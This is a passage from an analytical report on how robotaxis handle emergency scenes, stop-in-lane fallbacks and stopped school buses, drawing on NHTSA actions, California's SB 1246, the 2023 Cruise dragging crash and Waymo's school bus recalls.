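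Training data are another difficulty. Tandon and colleagues write that developers train automated vehicles for traffic that follows defined rules, and that rare situations are poorly represented in the data. A fleet can record thousands of ordinary green lights in an hour, but few cases of a firefighter waving a vehicle backwards around a hose. Emergency scenes also vary much more than green lights do. Developers can simulate extra examples, but someone must first decide how the simulated firefighters will behave.

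A human driver who has never seen a chemical spill can wind down the window and ask which way to go, or exchange glances and nods with the people directing traffic. A robotaxi has no equally fast way to communicate. Responders have to go through a remote operator or get into the car, and Tandon and colleagues note that this adds delay and extra steps to work in which crews make decisions within seconds.

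The procedure can also differ from one company's cars to another's, so a firefighter facing a stationary robotaxi may have to work out whose car it is before starting to move it. In Texas, Trefz, Ivie and colleagues (2025), in *First Responder Interactions with Automated Vehicles*, catalogued the plans for how responders should deal with automated vehicles and developed a guide to help responders recognise the vehicles. Their appendix on official standards for such plans covers 13 US states and the European Union.

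### NHTSA's letter of July 8, 2026

In NHTSA's letter to the developers of driverless systems, administrator Jonathan Morrison wrote that over several months the agency had identified a clear pattern of interference with police and other first responders. The agency had documented cars that drove directly into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to recognise and respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

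Morrison called the inability to "detect and appropriately respond" to such situations a "functional insufficiency". In automotive safety engineering, the term means a shortcoming in what a system can do as designed, rather than a fault such as a broken sensor. A car with a functional insufficiency can be unsafe even when its hardware works and its software runs without error. The term fits the Austin case because the car could have stopped in front of the ambulance without any malfunction.

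The phrase also covers both failing to detect a scene and failing to respond to it properly. The difference doesn't matter to an ambulance crew, and a regulator can reasonably demand both detection and a proper response. But the letter doesn't separate the two failures, so it is less useful as evidence of why the cars fail.

Morrison also wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'" An edge case is an unusual situation at the limit of what engineers designed a system to handle, and developers sometimes use the term to explain why a failure was hard to foresee. Whether emergency scenes are edge cases depends on whether one counts by car or by fleet. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026. If they came across one emergency scene every 10,000 miles, a figure chosen only for illustration, they would have met about 3,330, or 36 a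 day. An engineer looking through one car's data would find almost none of these encounters, though they would be routine for the city's fire crews.

The letter has less force than its tone suggests. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes it as a call to action, not a binding rule, and notes that it sets no performance standard. The letter names no company, but Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) says the target was clearly Waymo, which was then running driverless cars in 11 US cities. Because the letter gives no dates or places, outsiders can't check the pattern against police or fire records, or tell how many of the incidents involved the same company.

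### What the developers answered

Waymo did not immediately respond to a request for comment from Reuters, whose report Claims Journal carried. NHTSA had told developers that it would schedule meetings by the end of July to hear their solutions. Most public information about their responses comes from the agency. In the *SAE ATS Keynote*, a later speech to engineers, NHTSA's administrator said that many developers had responded very positively, a number had sent plans, and the agency was meeting with several of them. One response was a recall, which for an automated vehicle usually means a software update.

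The letter had no legal force, so it didn't have to achieve that much. But the speech includes no measure of whether the cars now behave better, and the administrator didn't identify the developer or the defect when he mentioned the recall. Four months after the letter, the Waymo near San Francisco tried to pass the police traffic break.

A measure would require an agreed test. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the press release that accompanied the letter, reports that the agency has begun developing national performance standards for automated vehicles and drafting its first major safety guidance for their developers since 2017. Tandon and colleagues describe a draft engineering standard, IEEE P3474, which proposes typical situations and metrics for judging whether people can understand and predict an automated system's behaviour. The situations include unclear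 right of way and encounters with pedestrians. A test with a fire engine on a narrow street would fit the same approach.

Separately, Representative Kevin Mullin announced a federal bill on July 28. KALW's *New federal bill would create safety regulations for driverless cars* (2026) reports that the bill would create a round-the-clock hotline for public officials and a process for asking companies to geofence an emergency, meaning to keep their cars away from it. KQED reports that companies would also have to give emergency personnel a response plan. California already requires a hotline and geofencing, so the bill would matter most in states that don't.

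### Who pays for a blocked ambulance

Cities have little power over the automated vehicles that block their streets. According to Askhoma, state officials regulate the vehicles in both California and Texas, and local fire and police departments can generally only ask a company to change how it operates. San Francisco's mayor, Lurie, welcomed Waymo onto the car-free part of Market Street in 2025, but he has little authority over the standards the cars must meet, according to Mission Local's *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (2026). He instead wrote to the state's transportation secretary to ask for proof that the vehicles could cope with large crowds and unusual traffic.

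After incidents in which robotaxis blocked first responders, new Texas regulations will require fleets to have a licence and an emergency response plan, and will strengthen state oversight, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). This approach is mainly preventive because it sets conditions for running a fleet at all.

California already had such conditions. A company must answer its emergency line within 30 seconds, and its remote operator must be able to immobilise the car, let a responder move it, or make it move as the responder directs. Within two minutes of an emergency geofencing message, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The DMV can't renew or expand a company's permit unless the company certifies that it meets the emergency line and remote operator requirements. But the state did not require companies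 to send anyone to the scene, which Conklin (2026) complained about on behalf of California's cities in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*.

Senate Bill 1246 changes that and adds financial penalties. The governor signed it on September 30, 2026, but it does not take effect until July 1, 2028. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) requires a manufacturer to send a technician immediately when a responder asks for one or when the manufacturer learns that one of its vehicles is obstructing traffic or emergency access. A violation is not a crime. A city attorney or county counsel has to sue for the penalty, and the court sets the amount, up to a limit.

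| Place | Who pays | For what | After how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Operators, if they lose permission to run a fleet | Failing to meet the licensing conditions | The conditions apply from the start |
| California, from July 2028 | Manufacturer, up to $5,000 per violation | Failing to dispatch a technician, or to warn local authorities of a fleetwide failure | At once |
| California, from July 2028 | Manufacturer, up to $10,000 per vehicle | Obstructing or interfering with emergency or police operations | More than 30 minutes after a responder requests a technician |
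| San Francisco, proposed | Company, through a fee that covers the city's costs | Causing a false emergency report or impeding a response | No minimum in the proposal as described |

The 30-minute rule would not cover most of the cases described so far. The ambulance in Austin waited for about two minutes. The car near Redwood City took about 30 minutes to move, so even if the officer had asked for a technician immediately, the delay would have been at or just under the limit. The company also avoids the larger penalty if a firefighter gives up waiting and drives the car away within 30 minutes, because that ends the obstruction.

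Another gap is that the clock starts when responders request a technician, which they can do by phone or through the car's two-way voice device. If the company doesn't pick up for 53 minutes, it could argue that nobody has made a request yet. The new law's penalties don't cover the separate duty to answer within 30 seconds, though a company that ignores that duty risks losing its permit.

A court must consider how serious the delay was and whether it was an isolated event, and may also consider circumstances beyond the manufacturer's control. A citywide power cut would give the manufacturer a plausible defence, but the manufacturer might still have to explain why it had too few staff to answer calls.

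An earlier version of the bill would have required remote drivers, remote assistants and local technicians to be in the United States and hold a California driver's licence, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The final law sets location and licence requirements only for remote drivers. It also leaves the DMV to write guidelines on reasonable response times by July 2028, taking into account factors such as location, traffic and fleet size. The narrower staffing rule partly addresses an objection in Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026), which argued in April that the bill imposed rigid instructions where the state should regulate performance.

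That objection has some merit, since even the final law mainly penalises slow recovery. A manufacturer could avoid most penalties by stationing technicians around a city, without programming its cars to pull over for a siren. Technicians would have helped in Redwood City, but could hardly have reached the Austin ambulance within two minutes. The bill also had more than one purpose. A union, SEIU California, sponsored it, and the law's findings list the displacement of transport workers among the legislature's concerns.

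San Francisco's proposal comes closer to charging for the original mistake. Connie Chan, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, wants a cost recovery fee for impeding an emergency response or causing a false report. According to Chinn's *San Francisco officials back robotaxi federal bill following Waymo incidents*, she was still drafting it in late July and was also pressing for a full account of how the vehicles had affected emergencies. The fee could apply to a two-minute delay. But if it covers only the city's expenses, the charge for two minutes of an ambulance crew's time would be small and would not reflect how the delay might harm the patient.

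SB 1246 may have more effect through its reporting rules. From July 2028, manufacturers must record obstructions, immobilisations, requests from responders and technicians' response times, and send these records to the DMV every quarter. The DMV must publish summary statistics for each manufacturer. Those statistics could include cases where an ambulance has to wait behind a robotaxi but there is no collision, which today's crash reports do not cover.

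## Stopping as the fallback

When a Level 4 car can't continue its trip, the software has to end the trip without a driver's help, usually by stopping in a minimal risk condition. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard that sets out the levels of automation, defines that condition as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip "cannot or should not be continued".

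Despite its name, a minimal risk condition doesn't have to carry the lowest achievable risk, as Koopman notes. The definition also covers only crashes, so it leaves out delays to other people. The March 2022 version of *Minimal risk condition*, from the British standards body BSI, had a wider aim, which included losses other than collisions.

### From trigger to recovery

The car falls back to stopping when a fault, such as the loss of a computing module, prevents the system from driving reliably, or when the car is outside the conditions its developer designed it for, as in a severe storm.

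The software then chooses where to stop. SAE allows a car to halt in its current path, move out of the active lane or drive back to its depot, depending on what failed and the circumstances. In one of SAE's examples, a faulty Level 4 car turns on its hazard lights, parks on the shoulder and summons help. But a car that halts in the middle of the road can also satisfy the definition.

The definition covers only what happens until the car stops. It doesn't limit how long the car may stay there or specify who must move it. In practice, a remote assistant's advice may get the car going again, or somebody has to come and drive it away.

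Some stops that hold up traffic are only pauses in the trip, not minimal risk conditions, though the driver behind can't tell the difference. In another SAE example, a car stops for an object in its lane, and a remote assistant looks through its cameras, recognises an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, writing for the internet law centre Stanford CIS (2022), argued that the definition is circular. Level 4 means the system can always reach a minimal risk condition by itself. If that condition is whatever state the system can manage, any system that reliably stops somewhere is Level 4. Smith proposed distinguishing the "attainable" condition, which is the best this particular driving system can do, from the "expected" condition, which is what a fully working system could do with the same vehicle in the same place.

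| Event | Attainable | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| The driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic | Stop in the lane | Stop in the lane |
| A blizzard makes a narrow road impassable | Stop in the lane | Stop in the lane |
| A collision with a deer destroys key sensors | Stop in the lane | Stop on the shoulder |

Smith says the driving system has failed in the deer case, even if stopping in the lane was the best it could do. His "expected" condition is close to a normative expectation, because it depends on what the car ought to do, not on how its developer built it.

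### Who bears the cost of a halt

Tandon and colleagues trace the fallback to an assumption that less movement means less risk. This is reasonable for the car's own movements, since a stationary car can't run anyone over. But it also depends on everyone else being able to adapt to an obstacle in the road.

The cost to others grows faster than the length of the stop. Suppose a car blocks the only lane for T minutes while λ vehicles arrive each minute and none can get past. A driver who arrives s minutes after the start waits T − s minutes, so the total waiting time is

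λT² / 2

ignoring the time the queue takes to clear. With six vehicles a minute, a 10-minute stop costs other drivers 300 minutes, or 5 hours. A 20-minute stop costs them 20 hours. Doubling the time it takes to recover the car therefore quadruples the delay, while the company loses the use of one car. The formula also counts a full bus as one vehicle, so it understates the delay on a bus route.

A vehicle that pulls over can still obstruct traffic. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several robotaxis pulled over as a precaution but partially blocked traffic, including at a ramp. According to Tandon and colleagues, a police officer had to intervene, and the obstruction made it harder for human drivers to see ahead.

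### Ten cars in North Beach

In August 2023, about ten Cruise robotaxis stopped at the same time in North Beach, a San Francisco neighbourhood with narrow streets. They stood close together in the travel lanes and could not clear the road. California's utilities commission had allowed Cruise to expand its paid service that same week. Cruise said that a large event had strained the wireless network and delayed its connection to the cars.

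Human drivers rarely fail together like this, because the causes are mostly independent. If each of ten drivers had a one-in-1,000 chance of stalling on a given evening, the chance of all ten stalling would be one in 10³⁰. But robotaxis from one company share software, maps and network connections, so safety figures for a single car can't be used to estimate the risk of many stalling at once. If there were a one-in-1,000 chance that evening of a network failure that stalls every robotaxi in a neighbourhood, ten robotaxis there would have the same chance of stalling together.

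Tandon and colleagues label the incident a control failure and recommend that disabled cars pull over before they stop. If the cars had lost only their connection, their brakes, steering and sensors presumably still worked, so they would have been expected to stop out of traffic wherever there was room at the kerb. Their short summary doesn't include how much room there was.

### The San Francisco power cut

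On December 20, 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. At one point it affected 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Videos showed several Waymos stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the delays to a backlog of requests for human confirmation. The company's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns, and its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car may also ask a person for confirmation before it goes. With so many signals dark at once, these requests spiked, and some cars waited for answers in already congested streets. A photo caption in the Bloomberg story instead described a Waymo as "unable to detect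 traffic lights", which would be a perception error.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. They could work well for years and then fail suddenly because requests queue when they arrive faster than staff can answer them. In an invented example, staff who can answer 10 requests a minute keep up with 9 a minute, apart from brief delays, but fall behind at 12. The backlog then grows by two a minute, so after an hour 120 cars are waiting and a new request takes 12 minutes to reach the front. Waymo's post doesn't give the actual number of requests, the number of stalled cars or the waiting times.

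Before Waymo published its explanation, Smith had suggested several possible causes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The cars might have lost their wireless connections, or their software might have rejected the remote assistants' recommendations. He also suspected poor systems for sorting and assigning requests, which can make delays grow well beyond what a staff shortage would cause. Waymo confirmed the backlog but didn't specify whether it came from a staff shortage, poor sorting, or both. Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car independently.

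If Waymo is right, the cars detected the dark signals and had a suitable rule for crossing, so the main problem was that they stood still when other drivers expected them to take their turn. However, all the evidence about what the software detected comes from Waymo.

Waymo later paused the service and directed its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. If the cars could park when told to, at least some of those stopped in traffic could probably have left the lane earlier. Smith writes that if a car waiting for advice simply pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, its system is arguably Level 3.

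After the power cut, Waymo began giving its cars information about regional outages so that they would cross dark intersections more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it also means fewer human checks. Police were directing traffic by hand at some intersections that day, and a car that applies the four-way-stop rule there without a human check could drive against an officer's signal.

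### The Cruise crash of October 2, 2023

At 9:29 that evening, an empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light in San Francisco, the Cruise car in the kerb lane. After the light turned green and both moved off, a woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking, and its driver fled.

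The impact sent her into the path of the Cruise car, which braked too late. She landed on its hood, then fell under the left front wheel, and the car stopped with her underneath.

The car requested guidance from remote staff in Arizona but began to pull over almost at once, without waiting for an answer. The staff connected within five seconds and saw that it was already moving. The car dragged the woman about 20 feet. Her body resisted the movement and made the front wheel spin, and the software responded to the wheel slip by slowing the car to a halt, with its left rear tyre on her legs. Without the wheel slip, it might have driven on for up to 100 feet.

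A bystander called emergency services about two minutes after the crash. Koopman found no indication that Cruise or its contractors called them, though the remote staff knew that a pedestrian had been hurt. When responders arrived, they used the car's voice link to ask the staff to keep the car still. The woman survived with severe injuries.

The software wrongly registered a side impact, after which Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over. Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to analyse the crash, found that the software also failed to register that the car was already in the lane beside the kerb, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. Without these errors, the car would presumably have remained stopped.

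The rule for side impacts was also faulty. Even if the side of the car really had struck a pedestrian, driving off would still have been dangerous, because the victim could have been lying beside a rear wheel. People expect drivers who have hit something to stay put until they know what it was, which a driver can do without having seen the victim. Exponent applied much the same standard when it concluded that an attentive human "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation".

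The software had taken a similar precaution less than half a second before the impact. It could not reliably classify the object ahead, so it braked, because Cruise had programmed it to treat such an object as a possible pedestrian. The software did not apply that rule when it decided to move again. Better perception could have prevented this dragging, but the car could still have driven off after other collisions with people.

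The published investigation doesn't explain why Cruise chose this rule, beyond wanting the vehicle to reach a minimal risk condition. Koopman suggests that public criticism of robotaxis blocking traffic may have motivated the choice. If he is right, Cruise's attempt to prevent jams like the one in North Beach contributed to a far worse injury.

### What Cruise did not tell regulators

By 3:45 the next morning, a message in Cruise's internal chat had described the dragging. More than 100 employees, including the chief executive, knew about it by the time the company spoke to regulators and the press. Cruise showed reporters a video that ended at impact. City officials saw the full video and asked about the dragging, but they had no power to regulate robotaxis.

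Cruise also tried to show NHTSA the full video, but technical problems kept the part with the dragging from playing, and employees left the dragging out of their spoken summary. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* adds that Cruise sent NHTSA a copy of the video that day. But the written crash report, which had to describe events after the crash, did not mention the dragging, and neither did a second report on October 11. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the first report to describe the dragging arrived on November 3.

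California's regulators also learned of the dragging late. The DMV says Cruise did not disclose it at their October 3 meeting and that the department heard about it from another agency. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. An employee of the CPUC, the state's utilities commission, requested information on October 5 and received the video two weeks later.

| Authority | Date | Penalty |
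|---|---|---|
| CPUC | June 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million and at least two years of additional reporting |
| U.S. Attorney's Office | November 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |

Claims Journal (2024) reported that the CPUC fined Cruise the maximum allowed, $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which it withheld information. Cruise had first offered $75,000. The three penalties add up to about $2.1 million, much less than the $8 million to $12 million that the woman reportedly received in a settlement. Losing its permits probably hurt the company more. Cruise cut 24% of its workforce, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

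At first, there was dispute over whether Cruise meant to deceive anyone. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm it hired, found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. Smith (2024) pointed out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report contained nothing about General Motors' internal discussions. The firm's finding carries less weight than Cruise's own admission ten months after the report came out, when the company accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation.

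The consent order is also a reason to be cautious about other crash narratives. Cruise reviewed its past reports to NHTSA and added details about the driving system or the incident to four of them. These were low-speed crashes without severe injuries, the kind that few outsiders would investigate. NHTSA also required Cruise to report its cars' known traffic violations every 90 days, including those without a citation. These reports could have been an unusually good source on unmet expectations, but General Motors abandoned the robotaxi service less than three months after the order.

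### The case for stopping

Human drivers also stop in the road when a driveshaft breaks. For a car that has lost important sensors, driving on could be much worse than blocking a lane. Suppose that moving to the kerb without those sensors has a one-in-10,000 chance of killing someone. At about $13 million per life, roughly the value US transport officials use, the expected loss is $1,300. If an hour of a driver's time is worth $20, the 10-minute blockage described earlier costs other people $100. On these figures, staying in the lane is better until the blockage lasts about 36 minutes.

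The comparison changes if an ambulance is in the queue. It also changes if the sensors work well and the risk of moving is closer to one in a million. Avoiding that risk would be worth only $13, so the car should pull over almost immediately.

Stopping is also the right response to a collision with a person, at least until someone has checked where that person is. Koopman considers a brief wait for remote assistance justified, regardless of public pressure to clear the road. Tandon and colleagues criticise the fallback but accept that stopping reduces the immediate risk of a crash.

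### Alternatives to a halt in the lane

Smith proposes a minimum standard under which a car that can't complete its trip should stop outside the active lanes, unless its surroundings or a fault outside the driving system prevents this. Weaknesses in the driving system would no longer excuse stopping in a bad place. He admits that the driving system is hard to separate from the rest of the vehicle, since a brake actuator, for instance, could belong to either.

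On its own, such a standard might encourage developers to repeat Cruise's mistake, because it favours getting out of the lane. It would also need Koopman's condition that the software must have located every vulnerable road user, including anyone who might be under the car, before the car moves. Requiring remote confirmation after a collision would add protection, but in a power cut that request could wait behind many others about dark traffic lights, so companies would have to handle collisions first.

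Koopman also argues that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early. A person on board could have prevented the dragging, and would probably have prevented or shortened many of the mass stalls. This is a good argument for keeping safety drivers while a system is immature, but keeping them permanently would cost a robotaxi company most of the savings from automation.

Tandon and colleagues favour cars that can take instructions from remote staff or from people at the scene through speech and gestures. Their paper reviews research, so its examples are weak evidence that these methods would work in a crowded street. A network failure would not block instructions from people at the scene if the car could process them on board, which is a clear advantage over remote help.

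Road design could help too. García, Camacho-Torregrosa and colleagues propose safe harbours and emergency refuge lanes where automated vehicles can stop. Highways may have space for these, but streets like those in North Beach usually don't.

When a whole fleet fails, better planning may help more than better driving. Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley have called for emergency plans that cover lost communications, overwhelmed remote assistants and retrieval crews, and robotaxis that obstruct roads. Smith wants local officials to take part because they are often well informed but have little power. A plan could specify when a company must withdraw its cars, so that it acts before they block the streets.

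New international rules may not record the problem well. On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems, which includes monitoring and reporting of vehicles in service, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Two months earlier, SAE had pointed out that the text required a report when a car fails to reach a "mitigated risk condition", a newer and more modest name for the same state, but not when it reaches that condition in an unsafe place, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). If the adopted version kept that wording, a company whose ten cars all reached this condition but blocked a neighbourhood would have no failed fallback to report.

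## School buses and attempts to correct the behaviour

When a school bus has its red lights flashing, people expect cars to stop and stay stopped. Texas law requires drivers approaching from either direction to wait until the lights go off, the bus moves, or its driver signals them to go on, though drivers on the far side of a divided road are exempt. Children rely on this rule when they cross. According to NHTSA figures reported by The Verge Today (2026), illegal passing killed 61 people between 2000 and 2023, and almost half of them were pedestrians under 18.

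From 2025 on, Waymo's cars repeatedly broke the school bus rule in Atlanta and Austin. Public documents describe how people found the violations, how Waymo tried to prevent more of them, and how regulators checked the fix.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 20, 2025 | Waymo issues the software release that it later blames |
| September 22 | A Waymo passes a stopped school bus in Atlanta |
| October 17 | NHTSA opens an investigation |
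| November 5–17 | Waymo installs a fix across its driverless fleet |
| November 20 | Austin's school district reports 19 violations and demands a pause during school travel hours |
| December 10 | Waymo files a recall |
| January 12, 2026 | A Waymo passes a bus in Austin after a remote assistant gives it a wrong answer |
| January 23 | The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, opens its own investigation |
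| March 25 | Another Waymo passes a bus in Austin |
| November 6 | NHTSA opens a second investigation, into whether the fix worked |

### How people found the violations

Atlanta television station WXIA-TV aired the first public evidence, a video of a Waymo driving around a school bus (Michigan Public, 2025). When NHTSA opened its investigation, it listed only that incident (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

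The news from Atlanta prompted Austin's school district to review footage from its own bus cameras, which it had installed to catch drivers who ignore the stop arm, the sign that swings out from the side of the bus. No bus driver had reported a Waymo to the district's police, assistant chief Travis Pickford said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The camera system sends suspected violations to a company called Bus Patrol, whose staff filter the clips. The district's police then decide which clips show violations and mail citations to the cars' registered owners, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

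Waymo had noticed the problem too. Its monitoring detected a car that slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus on September 22 and then drove on. In October, its engineers investigated a rise in such events. But Waymo reported no collisions, so the federal crash data would not have revealed the pattern. Outsiders could count the violations because Austin already had cameras that recorded them.

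### A courtesy that misfired

In its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributed the problem to programming that told its cars not to impede "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. A car waiting for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive off while the red lights were still flashing.

The feature had been in the cars for some time without causing the problem. The August software release changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions, and the new predictions caused the software to wrongly determine that the cars were holding up the bus. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September.

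If Waymo's account is correct, this is an unmet-expectation failure. The cars were stopping or had stopped for the bus, so they had detected it, and better cameras would not have prevented the error. The software made a wrong prediction and gave too much priority to getting out of the way. The expectation was normative, and children crossing in front of a stopped car had good reason to think it would stay there.

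Fire crews want robotaxis to get out of the way, but a rule that makes them do so can be dangerous around school buses, which are also large vehicles with flashing lights. A developer that tunes its cars to clear a path for ambulances therefore has to check what they do around school buses.

The defect does not explain every violation. Waymo linked it to 12 citations, dated from September 25 to November 14. The district's first 19 cases date from August 19, the first day of school, to November 14, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. At least seven of the Austin cases therefore probably had other causes, or causes that Waymo had not established, so one fix might not be enough.

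### What the Atlanta car could see

The Atlanta car came out of a side road or driveway on the right of the bus. By NHTSA's account, it stopped, steered right to avoid the corner of the bus, turned left across the front, and drove away along its left side. It passed children getting off the bus, the extended crossing arm at the front (a bar that keeps children from walking too close to the bumper), and the stop arm on the left.

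According to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, Waymo said that the bus was blocking the driveway its car was leaving, that the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible, and that the car kept a safe distance from the children.

Each account may be accurate for a different moment. A stop arm on the left of a bus is hard to see from the right, so missing it at first would not be a perception error, though a human driver who saw children climbing out of a school bus would probably have guessed that its lights were on. The car then drove around to the left side, where the arm was in plain view, and the software either failed to detect it or detected it and kept going. Without Waymo's data, the event is undeterminable under the procedure used here.

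### Violations after the fix

On November 5, 2025, Waymo told Austin ISD in a letter that software updates were in place. Two weeks later, the district replied in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025) that there had been five more violations since Waymo's letter. In one, a Waymo drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. It then continued through a crosswalk and an intersection where all the other vehicles had stopped. The district concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended" and demanded that Waymo suspend operations from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m.

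The five violations were weaker evidence than the district thought. Waymo installed the fix gradually and finished on November 17, and the latest of the 19 violations happened on November 14, so some or all of the five cars may still have been running the old software. Waymo's letter was misleading if it implied that the work was complete.

On November 24, NHTSA asked Waymo whether it had paused service, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's safety board decided on a recall eight days later. The company refused to suspend service and said its cars now handled encounters with school buses better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The board had looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, but the recall report gives no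 figures, so outsiders could not check the comparison.

The recall covered 3,067 vehicles but did not change how they drove, because all of them had the new software by November 17. A violation after that date is therefore evidence that the software did not fully fix the problem, even if it happened before the recall.

By December 1, a Waymo had passed a school bus that had been stopped with its signals on for nearly a minute, the Austin school district said in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. The car therefore had time to stop. Videos from December 11, 12 and 19 showed further violations, according to the news aggregator Particle.news' *Austin Schools Report New Waymo Bus Violations Despite Recall*. In one, a car slowed but never fully stopped as an adult and a child crossed. Another violation on January 12 brought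 the district's total to 24, School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reported.

Five violations in that period are too few to show whether the fix helped. Excluding holidays, the period had roughly five weeks of school. The earlier rate of 1.5 violations a week would have produced seven or eight on average in that time, but five or fewer would still occur by chance nearly one time in four.

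The car that slowed without stopping may have made a different kind of mistake from the cars that waited and then left. It could have made a perception error by failing to recognise the lights or the stop arm, or it could have recognised them and judged that it had room to pass. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said in early 2026 the company was working with the district to collect data on "different lighting patterns and different conditions", according to The Verge Today. Developers collect such data mainly to improve detection, so Waymo seems to have suspected that perception was part of the remaining problem.

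### A wrong answer from Michigan

The best-documented case occurred on January 12, 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs it from video. At about 7:55 a.m., in clear daylight, a school bus was picking up students on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through lanes each way and a turning lane. The bus's red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

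Three cars travelling in the same direction as the bus then passed it. The Waymo sent a question to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed in the lane beside the Waymo. The assistant answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. The car behind the Waymo followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus illegally, five of them with human drivers.

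The software was right to stop and had evidently detected a possible school bus. With perfect perception, it would not have needed to check with the human assistant. The event is a mixed case because the perception error was partly the assistant's, and because the car moved off after a one-word answer despite the software's uncertain classification. The NTSB has not yet determined why the assistant answered incorrectly.

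The case also shows how reliable an answer must be before a car should act on it. Suppose that passing a bus with active signals is 1,000 times as bad as waiting needlessly behind one without them. The car should go only if the chance that the signals are active is below about one in 1,000. If the software initially puts that chance at 50% and assistants answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time, a "No" lowers it to 2%, which is still 20 times too high. These numbers are invented, but waiting behind a school bus usually means only a short delay, and the car could have stayed where it was until the arms folded in.

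### The position in late 2026

The NTSB is still investigating and has not determined a probable cause. It has also looked into the March 25 violation, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the detailed final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean early 2027 at the soonest.

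NHTSA replaced its first investigation with a recall query, which examines whether the recall fixed the defect in 2,895 vehicles. Most of the violations NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal. The agency has not found that the fix failed, but the query could lead to a new or wider recall.

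Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. If true, that is a real change from the previous autumn, when Austin alone recorded a violation or two a week. But a car gets a citation only where a camera or a police officer catches it, and many districts have no cameras.

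NHTSA's finding and Waymo's claim could both be true, because the later violations may have clustered between November and March. Violations could also have become less frequent after the fix even though most of them came later. The fix was complete about three months into the school year, and the following 12 months contained nearly three times as many school weeks as those three months. Even if the weekly rate had halved, most violations would have come after the fix.

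Settling the matter would require knowing how often the cars met a stopped school bus. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for that number, for video showing each car's planned path next to its predictions for other road users, and for an explanation of the software's decision in each case. Those materials would answer most of the questions needed to tell a perception error from an unmet expectation. None of them are public, and according to Bot Mutiny, NHTSA marks even the total number of incidents as confidential.

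At the end of November 2026, Waymo issued two more recalls. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that one reason was that the cars did not stay stopped when police gave hand signals. The cause may be unrelated to the school bus problem, but the visible behaviour is the same as at many of the school buses, where the cars stopped as instructed and then left too early.

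### Writing the expectation as a rule

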